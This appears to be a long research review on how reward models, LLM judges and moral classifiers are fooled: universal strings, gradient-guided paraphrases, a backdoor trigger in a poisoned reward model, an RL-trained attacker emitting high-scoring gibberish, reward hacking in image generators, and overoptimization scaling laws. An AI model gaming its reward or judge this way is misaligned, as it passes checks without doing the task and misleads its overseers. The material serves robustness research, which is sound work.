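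The program was run on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string worked for more than 90% of the questions whose wrong answers the judge had originally rejected, though not necessarily the same string each time. This measure favors the attack because the program could draw on hundreds of strings. The median string worked on only 30.3% of questions, but if successes were independent, seven such strings would be enough to pass 90%. Attaching the strings to a complete wrong solution was much less effective and fooled the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

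Some of these errors come from odd formatting. When the researchers discarded every string that contained special symbols, role markers or words resembling a verdict, the success rate against a specialized judge called Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but against Qwen3-30B it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Replacing a rejected answer with one everyday word changed Qwen3-30B's verdict on 85% of the MATH problems. Strings that the program found with a small Llama model also worked on a much larger reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. In a sample of bad answers, the strings raised the share scoring 4 or higher from 37.7% to 80.9%.

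### Paraphrases aimed at weak spots

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that could only reword real answers. It started with 2,312 pairs of answers from a harmlessness test, where human annotators had chosen the better one in each pair, and with pairs based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about factual truth. The reward model's gradients measure how strongly its score would respond to a tiny change in each token. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the search used the gradients only to choose where to edit. It picked the five most influential positions in each answer, had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the reward model preferred the worse answer.

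A simpler attack added labels warning that the better answer was harmful or unreliable and stating that the worse one was safe or reliable. The program tried up to five pairs of labels and stopped at the first that reversed the model's ranking. The reversal rates below count only pairs of answers that the model had originally ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Harmlessness: correct at first | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by labels | TruthfulQA: correct at first | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by labels |
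|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

Other researchers had corrupted the last model by planting a trigger word in its training data. Adding that word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct harmlessness rankings, but this is weak evidence about uncorrupted models.

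The other rates probably overstate how sensitive the models are to wording alone. Beaver-7B ranked only 53.0% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, although its developers had trained it for safety. Many of its correct rankings must have been lucky or narrow, and a narrow ranking is easily reversed. On TruthfulQA, three of the models scored the supposedly false answer higher more than 70% of the time. Errors in the answer key may partly explain this, because a program marked answers as bad when they differed too much from the reference answers, and a true answer can be worded unusually.

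The study also assumes that the better answer is still better after rewording, but it reports no check of this by human readers. In one example, a user says that getting drunk feels good, and the better answer suggests other ways of handling stress in a serious tone. The reworded version gives much the same advice in a breezy tone, and a reader might well like it less. The labels raise a similar doubt, since an answer is arguably worse if it ends by warning people not to trust it.

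Edits seem to fool reward models much more often when they are chosen for that purpose. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased test items without consulting any model's scores, a reward model they had trained in the standard way lost 5.0 percentage points of accuracy on chat and 11.8 on safety. The gradient-guided search reversed between 30.7% and 53.2% of correct harmlessness rankings. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, and because the accuracy losses are net of wrong rankings that became right.

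The study then used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of the reversals inside the models. This is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier that compared the features of the two answers distinguished paraphrased harmlessness pairs from the originals with 92–95% accuracy, compared with 51–56% for one that used the raw activity. For the Llama model, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had probably learned to recognize GPT-4o's style as well as signs of instability.

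Repairing the rankings was harder. One method learns a correction to the score from the features. For the Llama model, it restored 81.3% of the harmlessness rankings that labels had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that paraphrases had reversed. The correction can undo the labels' effect by offsetting some stock phrases, without measuring harm any better. A second method, which suppresses the features that the edits activate most, restored 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs but spoiled about one in seven rankings of unedited pairs. The researchers generated the edits against the unrepaired model, so a new search against the repaired model might fool it more often.

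### Gibberish that outranks good answers

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to earn undeserved scores from reward models, and let it output gibberish. An earlier attack, Adv-RM, also trained a language model to earn undeserved scores, but required its output to be readable.

A language model stores its vocabulary as a numbered list of tokens and generates text as a sequence of those numbers. Zhang and colleagues had an attacking model generate an answer, then scrambled the answer by looking up its numbers in a different list. In one version of the attack, this was the list of the reward model, which had a different vocabulary. In the other, the two models shared a vocabulary, and the researchers shuffled the list once at random. The scrambling turned a fluent answer into fragments of code and various languages, which the reward model scored as a response to the original prompt.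 Without it, the attacking model would rarely have produced anything but ordinary language. Because the scrambling rule never changed, the attacker could learn which numbers to generate for a high score.

The reinforcement learning worked by rating each of the attacker's eight attempts at a prompt against the other seven:

A = (R − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

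Here R is the attempt's score. Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable, so the search can make progress even when every attempt scores badly. If seven attempts score −20 and one scores −12, the higher-scoring attempt has an A of roughly 2.5, and the attacker will produce more strings like it.

The attack with the shuffled vocabulary did start from very low scores. Its target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the first model in the table above, which came first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 prompts, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48. Before training, the scrambled answers averaged −18.15, and only nine of the 800 outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, they averaged +43.78, and all 800 outscored GPT-5's. The attack that used the reward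 model's own list averaged +33.64 and outscored GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time.

Both attacks also worked against a related reward model built on Qwen3-8B. On that model's scale, GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12, and the attacks' answers averaged +16.86 and +14.81. The weaker attack outscored GPT-5 in 743 of 800 attempts. Of its 57 failures, 48 came from six prompts on which it never succeeded.

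Zhang and colleagues read the strings themselves to establish that the reward models were wrong. They report no ratings from independent readers, which matters much less here than it does for paraphrases. When one prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attack's response was a jumble of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

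The high scores depend on the length of the responses. When the researchers cut off the responses from the +33.64 attack after 1,792 tokens, the average score was only about +7. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised it above +30. During training, the attacker could write up to 2,048 tokens and was scored only on the whole response, so it was not rewarded for making shorter versions score well. A developer who limited answers to 1,792 tokens would defeat these particular strings, but an attacker trained under that limit might find others.

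A strong optimizer can tolerate many errors in the middle of a reward model's ranking, but an error at the top is more serious because it determines what the optimizer chooses. Suppose a reward model gives an excellent answer 20 points, a mediocre one 14 and a bad one 15. It has ranked the bad answer above the mediocre one, but an optimizer that considers all three will still choose the excellent one. If a string of gibberish scores 44, the optimizer will choose the gibberish unless a better answer scores even higher.

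Ordinary chatbot training is unlikely to find these strings, however. It involves no scrambling, and a chatbot would almost never write such text on its own. The usual KL penalty would also count heavily against the gibberish. To take invented numbers, if the original chatbot gave each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of 1 in 100 and the trained one produced the string with near certainty, the KL divergence would be about 9,400 nats. At 0.01 points per nat, the penalty would be 94 points, while the gibberish beats GPT-5's answers by only 26. The short, ordinary strings in the work of Zhao and colleagues are a more immediate danger to training, because a model can produce them by chance.

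### From answer quality to moral verdicts

Engineers usually build reward models and moral judgment models in the same way, by adapting a pretrained language model with a much smaller set of human judgments. Wu and colleagues point out that reward models' training sets are small because human judgments are expensive, so a model can easily learn accidental patterns. They add that the model then has to judge a much wider range of text. Delphi's training data had gaps too, and an accidental pattern may explain its approval of genocide. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. The data evidently didn't determine how the models should treat those inputs, and moral labels wouldn't either.

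But a reward model grades a text, while a moral judgment model grades the act that a text describes. Gibberish is a terrible answer, so a reward model that scores it highly has made an error. Gibberish doesn't describe an act, though, so a moral judgment model's verdict of "okay" on it is meaningless and would probably do no harm. A search for serious moral errors has to keep the wrongful act and change something else, such as the wording or the excuse. This gives it much less freedom than Zhang and colleagues' attacker had.

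A reward model's score also has no fixed maximum, but a moral classifier chooses among a few verdicts or returns a probability of at most 1. If it gives both a kind act and an atrocity a 0.99 probability of being acceptable, the two tie, whereas the gibberish scored far above GPT-5's answers. An atrocity could still score far above a kind act if engineers used the unbounded number from which the classifier computes its probability. A verdict alone also gives a search less guidance than a score, since it doesn't change until an edit has fully succeeded.

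Some of the graders' failures may have no moral counterpart. If graders accept blank replies because they have solved the problem themselves, the rates that Zhao and colleagues found are weak evidence of how models judge actions, which usually have no reference solution to match.

The harmlessness pairs come closest to moral verdicts, because annotators had to consider how an answer might affect people. Reward models were not reassuringly stable on these pairs. Plain paraphrases also hurt the performance of Wu and colleagues' standard reward model more on safety than on chat or reasoning, possibly because its training data contained no explicit safety examples. Neither result suggests that judgments about harm are more robust than judgments about quality. Both results concern what a chatbot should say, which is a narrower question than what people should do.

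A brief literature search found no study in which a program optimized inputs against a moral classifier, though one may exist. The closest studies use prepared edits, persuasion or misleading cues. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) includes 200 pairs of minimally edited ETHICS scenarios, but its authors made the edits themselves. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model changes its verdict after reading a persuasive argument. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), models that process images and text reversed correct verdicts after reading a false background story. Some judged a picture by tick or cross marks added to it instead of by the scene it showed.

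*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested whether training in moral reasoning protects models from prompts that assign them a persona or present a task as fiction. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the training reduced the average damage from 0.162 to 0.031 on the study's scale, but the confidence intervals overlap. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on ETHICS from 78.0% to 66.5%.

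It is unclear what an automated search for moral errors would find in recent large language models. Researchers could hold a clearly wrong act fixed, let a program vary the rest of the description, and keep the descriptions that most raised the model's probability of approving the act. People would then have to judge those descriptions, because the program might have added circumstances that really do excuse the act.

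## Attacks on text compared with attacks on images and other continuous inputs

Finding a phrase that fools a moral judgment model is harder than finding a picture that fools an image classifier. A program can calculate which tiny changes in pixel brightness will help fool the classifier, but a word can only be changed by replacing it. If a search for misleading text fails, the model may have learned a sound concept of right and wrong, or the search may have been too weak.

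### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why classifiers with many inputs are easy to fool. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. The best attack raises every input that has a positive weight by e and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e. Each change adds e times the absolute weight, so the score rises by:

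Δs = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. Each input changes by at most e regardless of n, but the total effect grows with n.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has red, green and blue values. Most image files store each value at one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range, which is too small to see. If a linear model's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, changing every input by this amount in the direction that raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, to the score. If a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, that is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%.

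Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than an attacker's changes would. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

Changing a classifier's score causes an error only if the correct answer stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a linear classifier has adversarial inputs when its weights point in a very different direction from the correct weights. An attacker can then change the classifier's score a lot while barely changing the correct score.

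Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

The attack also works on deep networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues thought were close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this because it found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks use. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how far a deep network's score will move. But the attacker can still use the network's gradient to find a useful direction for every pixel at once.

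### Why text is harder to search

If a description of an act is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible descriptions of that length, far too many to try. Only about a million differ from the original in a single token, and a program can try all of those. If two tokens may change, there are about 475 billion possibilities. A program that changes one token at a time can get stuck when no single replacement helps, even if some combination would.

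Gradients are less useful for text. A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the gradient measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in that vector. A program can use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a token:

change in score ≈ gradient · (new vector − old vector)

But the new token's vector usually isn't close to the old token's, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The program has to test the promising replacements to find out which ones work.

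Edits to text are also visible, and they can change the right answer. Replacing one word can turn "I fed the dog" into "I hit the dog", whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change. Visibility matters less when an optimizer is training a chatbot, because the optimizer favors changes that raise the score, whether or not they are visible.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares the two kinds of attack on the same language models. Fort tried to force each model to continue a text with an exact sequence of tokens, either by replacing tokens in the input or by adjusting their vectors directly. In a model with 70 million parameters, it took about eight replaced tokens to control one output token, but adjusting a single token's vector was enough to control about 24 output tokens.

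The vector attack was almost 200 times stronger per token, but it also let the attacker control far more bits of input. A typical vector of 512 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 8,192 bits, while the choice of one token from 50,000 amounts to about 16 bits. Fort found that the two attacks differed in strength by less than a factor of two per bit of input. This suggests that language models are no better at resisting misleading text than misleading vectors, and that text gives an attacker fewer options. The largest model he tested had 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

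Fort thinks models are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the model has output dimensions. If he is right, a moral judgment model that reads a long story and returns one of five verdicts is vulnerable.

Training a language model to write the attack avoids part of the difficulty with text, because training can gradually change the probability that the model writes a word, even though the word itself can't change by a small amount. The gibberish attack on reward models made progress this way, without a gradient from the judge. A trained attacker can also write a string for a new prompt without starting the search again.

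### Image generators trained against a learned judge

Reward models for images learn from people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used such models to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps. Because pixel values are continuous, the reward model's gradient can pass back through the finished image to the generator's parameters. With a reward model that rates the beauty of images, this method raised the score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did.

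When Clark and colleagues trained the generator on a preference model called HPSv2, its average HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.3536. The gain was about twice the gap between the best and worst untuned generators in the comparison, which scored 0.2786 and 0.2355. When they trained the generator on a different preference model, PickScore, its HPSv2 score reached 0.2870. That was still above every untuned generator, so some of the improvement carried over from one preference model to the other. The much larger gain from training on HPSv2 itself probably came partly from preferences and errors specific to that model.

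Many of the images improved. After training on a mixture of rewards, the generator nearly always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, compared with less than half the time before. But training on the beauty score eventually made it produce nearly identical images. Clark and colleagues also report that their method can produce images that score higher but look worse.

This kind of failure can also happen without direct gradients. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning, which uses only the scores. As the reward, they used a preference model, an object detector, a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, or a combination of the first two. With each one, the generator made structural mistakes, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a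 bear's head.

The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had mistakes of this kind and the other did not. Eight existing reward models preferred the image without mistakes between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. An image generator trained to score well on these models would therefore lose little or no reward for drawing an extra arm.

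Still, the trained generators did better than the original on a separate benchmark. Training on the preference model raised the benchmark's realism score from 0.355 to 0.452, although several other measures collapsed when training went on much longer. *ImageReward* (2023) reports similar benefits from moderate optimization. Human raters preferred images from a generator tuned with a reward model's gradient to the original generator's images 58% of the time. When the researchers instead drew 64 images from the original generator and kept the highest-scoring one, raters preferred it 73% of the time. That method also produced higher scores than tuning did, so over this range people's preferences rose with the score.

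Sometimes a reward model accurately measures one part of quality but not the rest. *GDRO* (2026) describes an image generator that was rewarded when a text-recognition program could read the words in its images. The generator learned to make the words larger and straighter until they dominated the picture. The program read them correctly and the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, but the images lost detail and matched their prompts less well.

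The training procedure can also magnify meaningless differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that common image reward models give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt. Like the gibberish attack, reinforcement learning for images often measures each score relative to the spread within its group. If seven images score 0.280 and the eighth scores 0.281, the eighth gets the same boost as if it had scored 0.9. Training then mostly optimizes these tiny differences, and image quality falls while the score rises.

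*Reward Score Matching* (2026) found no sign that its improvements came from exploiting the reward more than the comparison methods did, apart from a modest fall in PickScore late in training. But this comparison can't rule out exploitation common to all the methods, and *PAST* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved for image generators trained by reinforcement learning.

### Predictive features that people don't perceive

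An image classifier can fail because it has learned a real pattern in the data that people can't perceive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation holds under the worst small change an attacker could make, and non-robust if such a change can destroy or reverse it.

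To test whether classifiers rely on non-robust features, the researchers started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabeled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat" and still look like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pictures, all of which seemed mislabeled to a person, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

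When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new classifier scored 63.3% on the normal pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a second version, they replaced each class's label with a fixed alternative, so that all the dogs might be labeled "cats". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, but this one scored 43.7%. It must have learned a good deal from the slight alterations, so they contained real information about what cats look like.

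Networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same non-robust features, which helps explain why an input that fools one network often fools others. This overlap also weakens the natural abstraction argument for shared concepts, because networks can agree about features that people don't perceive. Two AI systems that give the same verdicts may therefore share a human concept or just a pattern that predicts human labels.

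A network that is easily fooled may still have the human concept. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mostly contained features used by a robust classifier, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier that was fairly accurate and hard to fool. The robust information was already in the original pictures, but nothing in normal training favored it. A value model could likewise represent something close to human values (claim A) while its readout relied partly on other patterns and failed under search (claim C).

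*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features look meaningless in isolation but are small patterns connected to features that people recognize. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could perceive them. Perhaps they would for cats, since an invisible pattern that reliably indicates a cat is good evidence of one. This reasoning does not extend to values, because even if some pattern of punctuation perfectly predicted which acts people condemn, people would not think the punctuation made those acts wrong.

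The theory doesn't cover every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some use no predictive feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as exploiting weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Experiments on image labels also don't establish that moral judgment models rely on hidden features. The nearest example in text may be the reward model that partly recognized correct answers by the box around them, although a reader can see the box, unlike a hidden feature in an image.

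### Changing the consequences instead of the words

A moral case can also be described with continuous numbers. *ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026) describes each possible action with up to 22 numbers between 0 and 1, for quantities such as harm to others, fairness and deception. The system then changes these numbers and checks whether a model still chooses the same action. Its 17 kinds of change are meant to imitate manipulations such as pressure from an authority or corporate spin. No number may change by more than 0.5, and the total change may not exceed 2.0. Another rule keeps related quantities consistent, so that harm and welfare can't both rise.

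Chaudhari tested six models on 50 scenarios, with five randomly chosen changes to each, making 250 tests per model. Four of the models were simple scoring rules that he had written for comparison, and the other two were language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed none of its tests, and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, failed 55.

These results are weak evidence about how well models resist attack. The system picks its changes at random and doesn't use a model's responses to find changes that would produce worse ones, so it applies almost no optimization pressure. Chaudhari plans to try an automated search in future work.

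The changes also alter the moral facts, which is a more basic problem. If harm to others rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a good judge may well have to choose differently, yet the system can count that as a failure. A model that ignored the numbers would get a perfect score. Chaudhari concedes that this may partly explain Gemini's result, since its choices may not have depended much on the exact numbers. He reports no survey of what people would choose before and after the changes.

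He chose numbers over text because replacing "patient" with "subject", for example, isn't a meaningful ethical manipulation. But that makes the replacement a good test, because it shouldn't change a sound verdict. The language models didn't receive continuous input anyway, because the system wrote the numbers into a text prompt.

Invisible changes can add up to a large effect only when an input has many dimensions as well as continuous values, so even a model that took the numbers directly wouldn't have the weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues described. With 22 inputs, a mean weight of 0.01 and changes of 1/255, the score moves by less than 0.001, compared with 5.9 for the image. A model with so few inputs would probably have larger weights, but each number would then matter enough for people to notice a change that affected the verdict.

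### What a real optimizer can change

Training a chatbot resembles the image-generator experiments more than direct attacks on pixels, because the optimizer can change the text only through the chatbot's parameters. Starting from a trained generator limits which of the judge's errors the optimizer is likely to find. Stable Diffusion's high-scoring images were repetitive or ugly, but they were still pictures, whereas direct changes to pixels can produce high-scoring noise. Text is harder to optimize than pixels because the judge's gradient can't pass through a choice of words, but Hong and colleagues' work suggests that scores alone are enough to find errors. Pixel attacks therefore probably overstate the danger in ordinary chatbot training, and tests with a few fixed rewordings understate it.

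A system that acts in the world can't set each pixel in a camera image, and real experiments are slow and sometimes irreversible. But it can rearrange physical things, and if it has a good model of the world, it can compare many plans before it acts. It is more likely to find real situations that the judge overrates because it measures too little, as with the oversized words, than errors that depend on invisible noise.

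A judge would be easiest to fool inside a system that plans by adjusting its own internal vectors, because the system could follow the judge's gradient directly, with hundreds of dimensions per vector, as in Fort's stronger attack. But a high-scoring vector may not correspond to any plan the system can carry out. If the system has to turn the vector into words or actions and then judge the result again, the new score may be less inflated.

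For models that read only text, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that two automated text searches rarely made a safety-trained chatbot produce abusive language. To find out whether the chatbot was robust or the searches were weak, they built tests with known solutions, using brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce an unlikely word. They then gave the searches the same task. The better search solved 11.1% of the tests and the other 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, the better one solved only 30.6%.

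Chatbots that also accepted images were far easier to attack. Altered images made them produce abusive language in every trial, so some inputs could defeat their safety training, though not necessarily text inputs. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better method of searching for text attacks would also succeed, and the following month *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported such a method.

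Researchers could test a search for moral errors in the same way. They would first use brute force to find some harmless rewordings that flip a model's verdicts, then check whether the automated search finds them or similar ones. If it doesn't, its failure to find a wording that makes the model approve of genocide would be no reason to trust the model. Single-token changes to a short description don't require a clever search, because a program can try all million replacements and people need to read only those that flip the verdict.

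## What happened when systems were trained against moral and reward models

In three studies, researchers used a moral judgment model to steer another AI system, and the system's output or behavior improved. When researchers optimized language models hard against reward models, quality rose and then fell. The three studies applied much less optimization pressure, so their success is weak evidence that moral judgment models would still work under more.

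### Delphi as an editor

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to make GPT-2's stories kinder. They had trained GPT-2 to write five-sentence stories about everyday events. As GPT-2 wrote, it produced several likely continuations, and Delphi picked the one it rated most morally positive.

The researchers did this for 100 stories, and three people rated each one on qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty, and on whether the characters ended up better or worse off. The stories scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher on these measures than those from the strongest alternative methods, and the writing was no worse. They also outscored stories made with a positive-sentiment classifier in place of Delphi, so Delphi was probably doing more than selecting cheerful sentences.

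This is evidence that Delphi's verdicts are useful, because people judged the results. But Delphi could choose only among sentences to which GPT-2 already gave a high probability, so a sentence that Delphi badly overrated could do harm only if it was among them. GPT-2 didn't change in response to Delphi's choices, so it couldn't learn to write more sentences that Delphi overrated.

### A conscience for game players

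A game-playing agent is a harder test because it may earn points by doing wrong. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player reads a scene description and types a command. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, labelling the morally significant actions and rating the severity of each from 1 to 3. On expert players' routes, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

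The agent used GPT-2 to propose commands and a second network to estimate Q, the points that each command would eventually bring. A classifier trained on the ETHICS dataset then read the command as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." If its immorality score exceeded a threshold, the program lowered the command's value:

Q′ = Q − 10

The deduction was large enough to work as a ban. The researchers also tried a milder method that subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward whenever it took a forbidden action. For comparison, they ran both methods with the annotators' labels in place of the classifier. The immorality score in the table is the total severity of the agent's immoral actions in one play-through, averaged over the games.

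| Source of moral verdicts | Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier | Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotators' labels | Ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Annotators' labels | Reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier's ban reduced immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of points. The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which seems to be the same difference measured against the lower number, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for more than half of the total reduction, and immorality rose in three others.

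Training did give the agent some incentive to exploit the classifier's errors. If an immoral command earned points and the classifier failed to flag it, the command kept its high value and the agent would learn to use it. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 shows that the classifier missed many immoral commands. Many of these misses were probably ordinary errors, because the classifier saw only the command and couldn't tell from "I take the lamp" whether the lamp belonged to someone else.

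The agent showed no clear sign of learning to get around the classifier. Its rate of immoral actions stayed below that of the unrestrained agent throughout training. But it trained for only 15,000 steps and played poorly, completing less than 4% of the average game. Because the ban depended on a threshold, the agent also gained nothing by making an already acceptable command look more moral.

### Delphi as a value prior

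Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi in a similar set of games, but only before play began. Delphi was too large to run at every move. Instead, they had it judge actions from records of other games, some played by people and some by programs that knew the solutions. They then trained a model about a hundred times smaller to propose commands by imitating these records, and gave each example a weight proportional to:

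1 − P(bad)

P(bad) is the probability Delphi assigned to the action being bad in its context. An action with a 10% probability of being bad counted nine times as much as one with a 90% probability. Delphi thus served as a value prior, a source of moral information that shapes an agent's options before it learns the task. In the games, the agent learned only from points.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues measured harm per percentage point of the game completed. Their agent scored 0.33, 25% less than the 0.44 of the agent with the ETHICS classifier. Its total harm was only 15% lower, at 1.26 compared with 1.48. (These totals don't account for severity, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) A fairer comparison is with an agent that used the ETHICS classifier and learned from the same game records as the new agent. It scored 2.16, which suggests that Delphi's weighting helped considerably.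 When the researchers reversed the weighting to favor actions that Delphi rated as wrong, harm rose to 2.20.

All of these scores are approximate. When crowdworkers reviewed 210 of the labelled situations in context, they agreed only 67% of the time with the labels for whether an action was good or bad.

In another version, a smaller model trained like Delphi also reduced the agent's reward during play whenever it classified an action as wrong. This trained the agent more directly against a moral judgment model, and harm rose from 1.26 to 1.53 while completion fell from 3.76% to 2.45%.

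The agent may have learned to fool the moral judgment model. Another possible explanation is that pursuing points and good behavior at once is a difficult optimization problem that adds noise to training, as Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue. The earlier experiment supports this explanation, since a reward penalty worked much less well than a ban even when the verdicts came from the annotators' labels, so there was no model to fool. Tracking both the model's score and the true labels during training would help separate the two explanations. If behavior improved according to the model but worsened according to the labels, the agent would be exploiting the model's errors.

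### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized a language model's answers against a "proxy" reward model and checked the results with a larger "gold" reward model. The gold model, which had six billion parameters, replaced human judges, who would have cost too much to use at every stage of optimization. It also labelled the pairs of answers used to train the proxies, which had between three million and three billion parameters.

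One optimizer was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Its KL divergence from the original language model follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The other optimizer was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both optimizers, the gold score, which represents true quality, rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization.

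If d is the square root of the KL divergence, simple formulas describe the gold score's change from its starting value:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is the benefit of optimizing a little, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully on new data up to n = 60,000.

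With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.4d, so the curve peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and the gold score has risen by 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25.

| Answers compared | KL (nats) | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | +0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | +1.18 |
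| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | +1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | +1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

Choosing the best of ten answers achieves 72% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing the best of a hundred achieves 94%. The gain declines slowly after its peak because best-of-n needs vastly more samples to move a few nats further from the original model. With these numbers, losing the whole gain would take more samples than anyone could practically generate. Reinforcement learning can keep moving away from the original model with much less computation, since each step starts from the result of the last one. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

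The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Larger proxies had a smaller b and allowed a higher peak gold score. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model optimized against the same proxy gained less because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

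KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two optimizers. Reinforcement learning increased it far more for the same improvement, and some changes to a language model increase it without affecting the proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the optimizers by proxy score instead, the gold scores looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can help a developer who knows roughly where the gold score peaks avoid training past that point, but it doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

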